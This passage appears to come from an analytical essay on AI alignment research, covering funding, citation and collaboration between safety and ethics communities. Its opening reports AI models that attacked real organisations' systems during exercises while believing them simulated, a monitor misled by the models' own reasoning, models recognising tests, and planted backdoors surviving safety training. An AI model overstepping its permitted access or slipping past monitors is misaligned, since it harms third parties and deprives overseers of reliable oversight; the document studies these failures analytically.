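A more serious set of incidents came to light in 2026. Four Claude models were taking part in security exercises whose instructions described a fictional scenario without internet access. A configuration error gave them access, and in seven runs they entered or attacked real organisations' systems. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other cases as severe.

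Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers had restarted the most serious run from various points and edited the evidence shown to the model, Claude Mythos 5. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies that saw the same evidence without the preceding task were much more likely to recognise that a system was real.

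Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue, and that they had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no goals beyond those tasks and no attempt to conceal what the models had done. The company was assessing its own products, and METR, an outside evaluator, has agreed to investigate independently.

The finding about concealment needs a qualification, because Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily in follow-up questions when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer. A monitoring system flagged about half of the model's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the talk of simulation led the monitor to treat the actions as simulated too. A model can therefore mislead its overseers without planning to.

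Part of the cause may have been ordinary. Anthropic had trained a version of Mythos 5 on tasks meant to teach it limits, such as impossible ones that rewarded it for giving up honestly, but released a version without that training, partly because of weak evidence that the training made the model lazy. Employees found the released version more usable, and safety tests showed only a small difference. Later, a version trained on a wider range of these tasks scored about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This suggests the training reduces biased reasoning in simulated scenarios, though the comparison didn't measure recklessness.

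When Anthropic recreated the most serious incident in simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, and two newer models did so in roughly a third. These simulations are limited because the model correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake in every harmful run.

### How much is a clean test worth?

Small failures support some conclusions that don't depend on what a superintelligence would be like. The incidents show that a model can attack real systems without having any goal beyond its task, such as gaining power. The training experiments show that rewarding a minor fault can produce worse ones.

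A remedy's failure is also more informative than its success. If chat training can't remove a fault that researchers planted and know how to trigger, we can't rely on it to remove an unknown fault from a more capable model. But a remedy that works on today's models may depend on a weakness that later models won't have.

It is much harder to predict which kind of failure will become more common. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's errors into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. Suppose a person wants a room at 20 degrees. One thermostat always sets it to 23, and another sets it to 17 or 23 at random. Both are 3 degrees off every time, but only the first behaves as if it had the wrong goal. They found that larger models were more erratic in some experiments and less erratic in others. They expect future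 AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That is a reasonable reading of the accidents so far, but the experiments are weak support for a forecast because their results were mixed.

Concealment is the hardest case because it makes passing a test weaker evidence that a model is trustworthy. Suppose a training method has a 50% chance of producing a trustworthy model, and a trustworthy model always passes the tests. If an untrustworthy model passes 10% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the model is trustworthy to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or 91%. If an untrustworthy model can recognise tests and behaves well during them, it might pass 90% of the time. A pass then raises the chance only to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.45), or 53%.

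In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), British government testers report that two Claude models could distinguish test scenarios from real use when asked to. The models may not make this distinction unprompted or behave differently because of it. The testers found no sign that the newer model would sabotage safety research, but its ability to recognize tests makes that result harder to interpret.

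Researchers can estimate how often an untrustworthy current model would pass their tests by planting a hidden fault and checking whether the usual methods find or remove it. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when they saw a particular trigger, and the behaviour survived several kinds of safety training. However, a planted fault may be easier or harder to remove than one that arises by itself, and these models were not more capable than the people testing them. Nobody has measured how often an untrustworthy system would pass if it understood the tests better than its testers did, and ordinary failures such as deleted databases can't be used to estimate that rate.

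## How did the framings affect who paid for research?

The earliest planning work on value alignment was paid for by the usual funders of American computer science at the time. Weld and Etzioni, whose softbot deleted files to free disk space, called their paper "a call to arms", and they thanked the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the Office of Naval Research and a University of Washington research fund. Their acknowledgements list grant numbers without amounts or purposes, so we can't tell whether the agencies wanted research on harm or simply better planners.

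### A mild letter and ten million dollars

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter. The letter called for research to make sure that AI systems "do what we want them to do". It mentioned "potential pitfalls", but not extinction or superintelligence. By the time *AI Magazine* reprinted the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), nearly 7,000 people had signed it. Yudkowsky and Bostrom signed, and so did Weld, Etzioni and the head of Facebook's AI laboratory.

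Elon Musk, another signatory, then gave the institute $10 million for research. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes him explaining that he agreed with the "leading AI researchers" who were calling AI safety important.

Musk's own account is good evidence that the letter helped persuade him to donate. He was already worried about AI, having compared developing it to "summoning the demon" in October 2014, but the letter seems to have reassured him that experts shared some of his fear. That probably depended on its mild wording, since many signatories might have refused to sign a letter about extinction.

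The call for proposals that followed, Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), was less mild. It warned that creating AI of human or superhuman ability would be the biggest event in human history and "might also be the last". It gave priority to research that would keep AI beneficial even if it became far more capable than existing systems. But applicants could propose work on near-term problems if the solutions were likely to be first steps towards long-term solutions. The suggested topics included unemployment, privacy, and how a self-driving car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain damage to property.

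The institute also tried not to pay for research that would happen anyway. It expected good candidates for its grants to be poor candidates for funding from the NSF, DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) or a company's research budget.

Nearly 300 teams applied and 37 won grants. The Future of Life Institute has published several totals, from $6.5 million in its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* to $7.1 million in its *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016). Most of the money came from Musk. The rest came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because Musk's money would not have covered all the strong proposals, according to its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015).

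### What the money bought

Some of the winners proposed the kind of work the call's opening might suggest. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI planned to improve the institute's models of corrigible agents. Seth Baum proposed to use fault trees, diagrams of the ways something can go wrong, to map the steps by which people might build a superintelligence. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a policy research centre, according to Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

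Other winners studied everyday problems. Stefano Ermon wanted more reliable ways for a self-driving car to estimate whether a pedestrian will cross the road. Manuela Veloso wanted service robots to explain their choices. Long Ouyang, who later led the InstructGPT study at OpenAI, received $99,750 to work on software that writes programs from a user's short description. Future of Life Institute's *Democratizing Programming* presents this as a way to get computers to do what people actually want. Such software can be too literal and might return just "a" when a user asks for a word that starts with "a".

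Ouyang's own summary doesn't mention danger. When his funder, the Future of Life Institute (2017), publicised his work, it added that the communication gap between computers and people was one of the central problems in AI safety.

The funding of Daniel Weld, who co-wrote the softbot paper, is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Future of Life Institute's *Computational Ethics for Probabilistic Planning* (2023) records a $200,000 grant to him under the 2015 programme. He proposed to help planning systems distinguish "between good and bad side effects of their actions". He had worked on a very similar problem in 1994 with money from the NSF and the Navy, so he evidently didn't get the problem from the catastrophic framing, though that framing may have helped him get funding to return to it.

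Weld didn't stay with it for long. In October 2016, *AI Researcher Daniel Weld* (Kumar, 2016) described him working on systems that explain their decisions and on "unknown unknowns", cases where a system is confident and wrong. For example, a program that has seen only brown and black dogs may be sure that a white dog isn't a dog. Weld also wanted AI systems to get a person's approval before carrying out an unfamiliar plan. His examples came from medicine, finance and criminal justice, and a researcher could have pursued any of them without considering superintelligence.

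### Did applicants reword old work?

Some applicants borrowed the call's language. Michael Webb, an economist studying taxes in an automated economy, promised to address how we "maximize the societal benefit of AI", which the call had asked research to do. Peter Asaro's project on legal liability concerned machines that "supersede current capabilities", another phrase from the call. Ouyang described his aim as "valid behavior", and "validity" was on the call's list of computer science topics.

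Most people who apply for grants fit the descriptions of their work to the funder, but they may still have planned new research.

Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme after the projects had been running for a year and a half. It had become "somewhat more concerned" about proposals that addressed safety in name while continuing work the researchers would have done anyway. Open Philanthropy mostly avoided naming projects, to protect reputations, but it did sort many of the 37 into groups:

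- Nine looked promising and seemed unlikely to have happened without the programme.
- Another four seemed particularly likely to help the field grow.
- Six were about policy and strategy, and at least some of those might well have gone ahead regardless.
- Eight went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community, who would have been "somewhat likely" to do similar work with or without the grant.

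People in the last group were already likely to be worried about existential risk. If Open Philanthropy was right, they would have kept working on the problem out of conviction, and the money made more difference to researchers who weren't yet committed to it.

If the programme made only the nine projects possible, it spent almost $800,000 for each. The true figure is probably lower, because Open Philanthropy didn't say whether the four field-building projects, or several others, would have happened anyway. Open Philanthropy also had low confidence in its judgements and was assessing a programme it had helped to pay for. It thought the larger benefits were making safety research seem legitimate and getting researchers in neighbouring fields to consider it, both of which are hard to count.

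The terms of the grants may have encouraged people to continue existing work. The institute had told finalists that cheaper proposals stood a better chance. Many projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected one graduate student to cost. A professor can use $60,000 to extend a project that already has staff and equipment, but would struggle to start a new one.

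The rejected applicants would make a good comparison group. If most of them went on to publish the research they had proposed, the grants changed little. But outsiders can't check this, because the rejected proposals are confidential.

### A centre that needed a patron

The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley is a stronger example of funding making a difference. Open Philanthropy (2016) recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the center under Stuart Russell. Open Philanthropy understood that Russell wouldn't plan to announce such a center without substantial new funding, and knew of nobody else likely to provide it soon.

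Russell also had roughly $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. He had applied to the NSF for a further grant of about $7–10 million over ten years. Ordinary science funding might therefore have paid for much of the same research, but Open Philanthropy thought the NSF grant would be very hard to win and chose not to wait for the result.

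Open Philanthropy classed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI, part of its programme on global catastrophic risks. It said that Russell seemed more focused on reducing these risks than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority it knew of. The catastrophic framing influenced whom Open Philanthropy funded. It had less effect on the research topics, which included learning what people value from text and video, allowing for human inconsistency, and handling trade-offs between people, all of which also matter for a household robot.

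The Berkeley group released its first paper on assistance games, the centre's best-known idea, in June 2016, two months before this grant. The money then allowed the group to grow. Open Philanthropy later recommended $200,000 more for students and postdoctoral researchers, and $11,955,246 in 2021 to renew the centre's funding, bringing the total to about $17.7 million.

### The same worry in a government's words

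The open letter also reached government funders. According to Open Philanthropy, an NSF programme director contacted Russell partly because of the letter, and Russell then argued for including language similar to the institute's in an NSF call for proposals. This is fairly direct evidence that the letter influenced what a public agency asked for, but not that the agency spent more, since a call's wording can change without its budget changing.

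Eight years after the letter, the National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy ran a programme together, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). They planned to award $20 million over two years for research on systems with machine-learning components. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million, again under the heading of potential risks from advanced AI.

The call is about hospitals, courts, finance and autonomous vehicles, where systems must cope with extreme events and "unknown unknowns". It does not mention extinction, but one of the failures it lists, "competently achieving unintended objectives", would describe both the softbot and the paperclip maximiser.

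The first 11 projects shared $10.9 million. According to the National Science Foundation's *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies*, they include a system that monitors self-driving cars and home robots and intervenes when necessary, a study of power systems in rare events, and stress tests for autonomous vehicles. Only the title of Harvard's project, on generative AI such as ChatGPT, mentions the long term. So a funder worried about catastrophe helped pay for research mostly on ordinary machines, which makes sense if it expected the methods to carry over to more powerful ones.

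The NSF also did more than the 2015 call to keep researchers from relabelling old projects as safety work. It excluded proposals that would make systems safer mainly as a by-product of better scores on standard tasks. Applicants had to state exactly what they meant by safety and how they would test for it. Researchers could still relabel an old project, but they would have to add a safety test that it could fail.

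### Control, trust and copyright

By 2025, the UK government was raising money specifically for alignment research. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* warned that future systems may operate "in ways we cannot fully understand or control" and offered researchers grants of £50,000 to £1 million. In February 2026, the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced that the fund had passed £27 million and would support 60 projects in eight countries.

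The announcement also gives a reason for the research that has little to do with losing control of AI. AI minister Kanishka Narayan called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and said alignment research deals with it directly. The government hoped trusted systems would raise productivity and shorten medical scans. The project also offered private investment to researchers with alignment methods they could sell.

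OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also contributed. The 2015 call had presented its programme as distinct from corporate research, but companies were now helping to pay for a similar one.

Companies' internal spending on alignment is harder to estimate, because teaching a model to follow instructions is also part of making the product. Companies have sometimes used the catastrophic framing for this work. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would work on controlling superintelligence, but it disbanded the team the following year.

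Foundations concerned with the present effects of AI have also committed large sums. In 2025, the MacArthur Foundation and nine others announced Humanity AI, a $500 million commitment over five years. MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, said the stakes were too high to leave decisions to "a handful of companies". The money is for work on democracy, education, culture, labour and security, including protecting artists' copyright and scrutinising automated lending decisions. Causeartist lists the AI Now Institute and the DAIR Institute, two research groups in the AI ethics community, among the early recipients.

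| Funder | Year | Amount | Wording of the problem | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, with Musk and Open Philanthropy | 2015 | $6.5–7.1 million | Keeping AI "robust and beneficial" even if it far exceeds current abilities | Corrigible agents, side effects, service robots, law, economics |
| Open Philanthropy, for the Berkeley centre | 2016 and 2021 | $5.6 million, then $12.0 million | "Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence" | Learning what people value, human inconsistency, student training |
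| National Science Foundation, with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | 2023–24 | $20 million planned | Safety in "high-stakes settings" | Vehicles, home robots, power systems, generative AI |
| UK government and partners | 2025–26 | Over £27 million | Systems that people can't predict or control; public trust | 60 alignment projects in several disciplines |
| MacArthur Foundation and nine others | 2025 | $500 million over five years | People's say in how AI affects their lives | Democracy, education, culture, labour, security |

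The largest sum in the table went to present concerns, so a funder can evidently raise a lot of money without talking about extinction. But these amounts can't show which framing attracts more, because the table covers only a few programmes and Humanity AI funds a far wider range of activities than technical alignment research.

### Recruiting people as well as raising money

Grant programmes also need applicants, and Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, working with Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, studied how the existential safety community found and trained them. According to the center, they looked at career advice and web forums, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They argued that these activities reinforce one another and have formed a single "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge.

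They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student, whose choice of work the framing influences long before she applies for a grant. She joins a campus group and reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and discussions on online forums persuade her to make a career of reducing risks from AI. She takes a job building language models and spends her free time reading safety papers that other members have posted on the same forums.

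Ahmed and colleagues interpreted a culture and didn't try to measure causes. They described the four activities and how they fit together, and chose not to examine the AI ethics community as closely. Other academic fields also have career advisers, forums and prizes, so without a comparison the study can't show that these explain the growth of the community it describes. It is better evidence of how members pass on their concerns to newcomers.

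Later writers have used the study to support stronger claims than it makes. Wang cites it as describing a culture that "drives much of today's research", but Ahmed and colleagues said only that the community's ideas were gaining influence.

In one early discussion, the people it describes said little about its argument. Someone posted the abstract and introduction on one of the community's forums, and a reader replied that the text was hard to read and its main point hard to find. The poster explained that somebody else had written the paper. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* does address the argument. It agrees that researchers worried about existential risk built an intellectual world of their own, and suggests that they escaped some of academia's "baggage" but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

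### Would the money have come anyway?

In 2015 and 2016, a few rich donors who feared a catastrophe paid for alignment research. This was several years before chat assistants made alignment valuable to companies, so commercial demand explains little of the funding in those years.

Demand explains much more of the later funding. The 2015 letter had described how, once a technology is worth money, even small improvements can justify large investments. After RLHF proved useful in products, companies had their own reasons to pay for alignment research. Their contributions to the Alignment Project are harder to explain this way, because that money goes to outside researchers whose results competitors may also use. Companies may want those results anyway, or they may want to look responsible to a government that could regulate them.

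The collapse of one large donor offers a rough test of how much the existential safety community depended on that donor's money. In 2022, the FTX Future Fund, a charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, committed large sums to the community's organisations. The exchange went bankrupt that November and the fund dissolved. Ahmed and colleagues nevertheless found the community "still going strong".

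This suggests that shared beliefs could hold the community together when a major source of money disappeared. But Open Philanthropy was still making grants, and interest in AI surged when OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy.

A funder could test the effect of framing more directly by sending reviewers two versions of the same proposal, one about a household robot and one about a system that escapes human control. If reviewers gave the second version more money, the wording would explain the difference.

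## Do the research communities read and work with one another?

Citations of Weld and Etzioni's softbot paper are a simple test of whether researchers read outside their own group. The paper appeared twenty years before MIRI and Russell began discussing alignment, so later writers on side effects had good reason to cite it. A citation shows that they knew about the paper, though they may not have read it closely or used its ideas.

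### Who cited the softbot?

MIRI's researchers, who belonged to the community that worried most about superintelligence, quote Weld and Etzioni near the end of the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*. Weld and Etzioni feared that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone could make them safe. MIRI's researchers raise the opposite concern: "what if society fails to reject systems that are unsafe?" They end with a call to arms, as Weld and Etzioni had issued a "call to arms" before them.

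MIRI's researchers adopted the warning from the softbot work but not its method. Their agenda asks how to get a superintelligent system to have only a small impact on the world, which is the softbot's problem on a much larger scale, but for that problem they refer readers to a 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom. They had some reason to look elsewhere. A dont-disturb order works when the user can name the condition to protect, and they were asking how to tell a machine to leave the physical world alone when its own memory is part of that world. They also wanted a system that notices what its training examples leave open and asks its operators about it. The robot that asks about the carpet solves a small, well-defined version of that problem.

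In 2016, Amodei and colleagues mentioned Weld and Etzioni in one sentence, as part of a list of earlier calls for work on safety. They cited an unusually broad range of sources, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky, several MIRI papers, the Berkeley group's new work on assistance games and the off switch, and engineers who had formally verified an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They also thanked Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley and Jessica Taylor of MIRI for discussions.

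The Berkeley group's *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* doesn't cite the softbot work. Its 26 references include works by Wiener, Bostrom, and Fern and colleagues, as well as research on how a robot's movements can reveal its intentions and a 1975 management article called "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B".

More surprisingly, Mechergui and Sreedharan didn't cite it either in their 2023 preprint about the tea-making robot, although they work in Weld and Etzioni's field. They also didn't cite Amodei and colleagues, Bostrom or MIRI. They traced the general danger to Turing and Wiener, and credited the Berkeley group with establishing the modern form of the problem. They described value alignment and human-aware planning (planning that allows for what people believe about the robot) as "currently disparate research areas" and hoped to connect them.

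A year later, Mechergui and Sreedharan did cite Weld and Etzioni in their paper on reward functions, grouping them with Zhang, Klassen and others who mostly accept the user's stated reward but add limits on side effects.

| Work | Community | Does it cite Weld and Etzioni? | Whom else it cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* | Existential safety | Yes, for their warning | Bostrom, Omohundro, Russell's early work on learning rewards |
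| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Machine learning | Yes, in one sentence | Bostrom, MIRI, the Berkeley group |
| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2016 | Robotics | No | Wiener, Bostrom, economists |
| Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023 | Planning | No | Turing, Wiener, the Berkeley group |
| Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024 | Planning | Yes, for limits on side effects | The Berkeley group, other planning researchers |

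The planning researchers Mechergui and Sreedharan seem to have got the idea of catastrophe second-hand. They cite the Berkeley paper for their claim that pursuing a wrong objective could be disastrous. That paper mentions Bostrom only in passing, and illustrates the problem with King Midas and a vacuum robot that keeps dumping dirt so that it can clean it up again. Mechergui and Sreedharan could adopt the problem and its mathematics without reading any books about extinction. Klassen and colleagues evidently read more widely, since they quoted Amodei and colleagues' warning about agents that resist change.

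Machine learning researchers continued to read the existential safety community's work. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and colleagues list the earlier work they built on, including two MIRI agendas and work by Amodei and colleagues and by Christiano. By 2025, a single paper could cite work from the separate lines. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) cites Mechergui and Sreedharan's tea paper, a critique called "Problems with 'Friendly AI'", and a study, from the main HRI conference, of people and robots adapting to each other.

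A few reference lists can't show how common such reading is, and they provide very little evidence about HRI. Anca Dragan, a prominent HRI researcher, co-wrote the Berkeley paper, so it is a poor guide to what other HRI researchers read.

### How often do safety and ethics researchers write together?

A much larger study covers collaboration, though it compares different groups. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025 at twelve venues. Four of these cover AI and machine learning in general, five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics, fairness or trustworthy systems. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard papers mainly about something else. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, 2,874 had only safety keywords,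 2,959 had only ethics keywords and 609 had both.

They then took the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers and linked any two who had written one together. Of these links, 83.1% joined people in the same group, a tendency sociologists call homophily.

Roytburg and Miller report that the share of links within a group, 83.1%, is well above chance, but they don't give the chance figure. Their other results allow a rough estimate. Among links involving a safety author, 73.5% went to another safety author, and the equivalent for ethics was 68.2%. So of every 100 links, about 47 joined two safety authors, 36 joined two ethics authors and 17 joined one of each. If the same people had chosen partners without regard to group, about 51 of the 100 links would have stayed within a group.

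Part of the difference between 51% and 83% comes from the definitions. Someone whose papers contain only safety keywords can't have written with someone whose papers contain only ethics keywords, because a joint paper would give at least one of them a keyword from the other list. So every collaboration between the two sides involves at least one author who has used both kinds of keyword. These authors make up 51% of the total, and Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they assigned them to a side. Their statement that over four in five collaborations are between people "exclusively focused" on one subject is therefore too strong.

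They also linked papers that shared an author, and this network looks less divided. Overall, 71.2% of links stayed within a subject, but only 46.5% of links from safety papers did. The rest led to ethics papers, which is hard to reconcile with two separate communities. Roytburg and Miller attribute these connections to a small number of people who publish on both subjects.

To find out how much depends on those people, they measured the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author. For example, Ana is two steps from Ben if both have written with Chloe but not with each other. They then counted how many of these chains ran through the 1% of authors with the most co-authors, roughly 46 people.

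They compared the results with two "null models", which estimate what chance alone would produce. In the first, they left the network unchanged and assigned the safety and ethics labels at random. In the second, they kept each person's number of co-authors but changed who those co-authors were.

| Measure | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest chains between groups that run through the top 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
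| Shortest chains between groups that run through the top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Pairs from different groups within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% | – |

The top 1% of authors would carry 52.9% of the chains even if the safety and ethics labels were meaningless, so only about 5 of the 58 percentage points are related to those labels. The rest arises because a few people in the network have a great many co-authors. Roytburg and Miller also call the connections extremely fragile, because the top 1%'s share falls to zero once they remove the 100 best-connected authors. But 100 authors is more than twice the number in the top 1%, and the share also falls to zero in both null models.

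The last row of the table is better evidence of a divide, since people from different groups are less likely to be within five steps of each other than chance would predict, though the gap is modest. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors are within five steps, so an ethics author is slightly more likely to be that close to a safety author than to another ethics author. For pairs of safety authors, the figure is 23.6%. Within seven steps, the difference between cross-group pairs and the average for within-group pairs is no longer statistically significant.

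The 21.5% baseline may also be too high. The average over all pairs of single-subject authors, weighted by group size, is about 18.6%, so the baseline probably includes better-connected people, most likely those who publish on both subjects. Compared with 18.6%, the shortfall is less than two points.

The study supports a milder conclusion than the "deeply insular structure" its abstract describes. Safety and ethics researchers tend to co-author papers within their own field, but many people publish on both subjects, and most co-authorship chains between almost any two groups in this network would run through a few well-connected authors.

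The study can't show whether people who use everyday and catastrophic framings work together, because it divides the field into safety and ethics instead. Its safety keywords include "explainability", "human feedback" and "jailbreaking" (getting a model to break its own rules), so a paper about a shopping chatbot could count as safety research. Mechergui and Sreedharan's tea paper appeared at one of the twelve venues in 2024, and its published abstract contains another safety keyword, "objective misspecification". And an ethics paper might deal with mass surveillance, whose effects could be vast and very hard to undo.

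The twelve venues also include no conferences on human-robot interaction or planning. Roytburg and Miller counted joint papers rather than citations, so, as they acknowledge, they did not measure who reads whom. For example, Amodei and colleagues cited Weld and Etzioni but never wrote a paper with them.

### What machine learning researchers made of the warnings

Researchers may ignore another group's work partly because of how it is presented. In a small pilot study in 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed introductory texts and talks on AI safety to 28 machine learning researchers, chosen at random from authors at three leading conferences. The researchers rated each item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

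The researchers preferred technical material by people in their own field. Their favourite was a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, one of Amodei's co-authors on the office robot paper, about how AI systems can change qualitatively as they grow. A talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI ranked last of the eight. In their comments, readers repeatedly objected to philosophical approaches, speculation, and a focus on existential risk or on fear, and said they wanted empirical evidence. Gates observed that effective altruists liked three of the less popular items, and suggested that what appeals to them may not work on machine learning researchers.

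A reader who commented on the results objected that liking an article is different from being persuaded by it. Steinhardt's four posts hardly discuss the risks of AI until the last one, so they may have done well by avoiding the contentious part. The items also differed in author, length and format, so the scores don't measure the effect of framing alone. Paul Christiano, another co-author of the office robot paper, finished sixth.

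The objection is right about persuasion, but researchers may stop reading a text they dislike. The pilot is reasonable evidence that an emphasis on extinction put off some machine learning researchers in 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

Gates had also interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March of that year, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two major conferences. Gates presented them with the arguments that highly intelligent systems won't pursue exactly what their designers intended and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. The researchers were divided on both arguments. About three quarters of them had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

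Of the 55 researchers who answered a question about working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. The share across the whole field is probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask researchers who had already rejected the arguments. Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Some of those who weren't interested wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems. Amodei and colleagues had offered this kind of thing six years earlier, with their cleaning robot and list of experiments, but many of the people they hoped to reach apparently still hadn't come across it or hadn't connected it with "alignment".

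Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These figures are impressive for a single conversation, but there was no comparison group, and people may exaggerate a conversation's influence when the interviewer is the one asking about it.

Field used 42 of the interview transcripts to write nine statements for the 2025 survey of 111 experts. In that survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements and evidently saw no contradiction between them.

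Many respondents knew little of the literature they were judging. Only 21% said they knew a fair amount or more about instrumental convergence, the argument that Omohundro illustrated with his chess robot. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than disagreement.

The survey only weakly supports this explanation. Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. This was the strongest correlation between familiarity and the main beliefs about risk, but at −0.30 it accounts for only about 9% of the variation in answers. Familiarity with the concepts had almost no relationship with whether respondents thought researchers should be concerned. A person can understand the argument about the off switch and still find it unconvincing, as the Utrecht critics of the chess example did.

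Respondents found Russell's passage, from his 2014 essay "Of Myths and Moonshine", the most convincing of the survey's four randomly assigned passages. Gates and Burns had also used that essay. But no passage produced a statistically significant change in opinion, whether it was Russell's argument, a vivid near-future scenario or an ordinary news story. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so Field could have detected only a large effect. Together with the interviews, these results suggest that the choice of text may matter less than having somebody there to answer objections. A proper test would compare the two methods directly.

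### Publishing among friends

The groups are distant partly because machine learning researchers dislike speculation. Another reason is that the existential safety community set up its own training programmes, funders and forums, as Ahmed and colleagues also found.

Transformer, a publication whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving, argues that these institutions have become too insular. Many researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area and London are friends or former colleagues of the people who fund, hire or evaluate them. They often publish first on LessWrong or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where professional work on alignment isn't enough to earn membership. People in such a setting can easily mistake groupthink for agreement.

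The clearest problem is duplicated work. Researchers in language processing have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour through its internal workings, don't engage with established conferences and so keep rediscovering existing methods. Other critics compared research on "scheming" by AI models with studies of ape language fifty years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language were too ready to see it. These critics wanted stricter standards of evidence because they took the risk of scheming seriously.

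There is also a good case for separate institutions. Until recently, most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe", in David Krueger's words, so anyone who wanted to work on it had to find colleagues elsewhere. Universities can't afford to train the largest models, and many researchers believe they need to work at a company to study them. Companies may discourage inconvenient results. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before publication, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. An independent non-profit can avoid some of the problems of both universities and companies.

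Defenders of the separate institutions also argue that conferences are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in computer science isn't always worth the wait, since some overworked reviewers have a chatbot do it for them.

The argument from speed justifies publishing before review, as most machine learning researchers now do, but not leaving outsiders out, because a researcher can post a paper immediately and then ask a sceptic in another field to read it. In 2023, Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities had given him for not publishing at machine learning conferences. They said that they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write such papers,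 and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. The first reason is a fair description of insularity, and only the last has much to do with speed.

The separation may be shrinking from the academic side. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with alignment mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years. This brings in new people, but many will learn the subject from the same mentors.

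### Putting everyone in the same room

Researchers have tried to share venues since at least January 2015, when AAAI, a large general AI conference, hosted its first international workshop on AI and ethics. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the shutdown problem with MIRI, had a paper accepted there on how an agent might come to hold new values. Existential safety researchers were therefore presenting their work as ethics before "safety" and "ethics" became firmly separate labels.

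General conferences still bring the groups to the same place. Mechergui and Sreedharan published their tea paper at AAAI, where machine learning and ethics researchers also publish. But AAAI accounts for more than 14,000 papers in Roytburg and Miller's collection, so a planning researcher could attend every year without meeting anyone who works on corrigibility.

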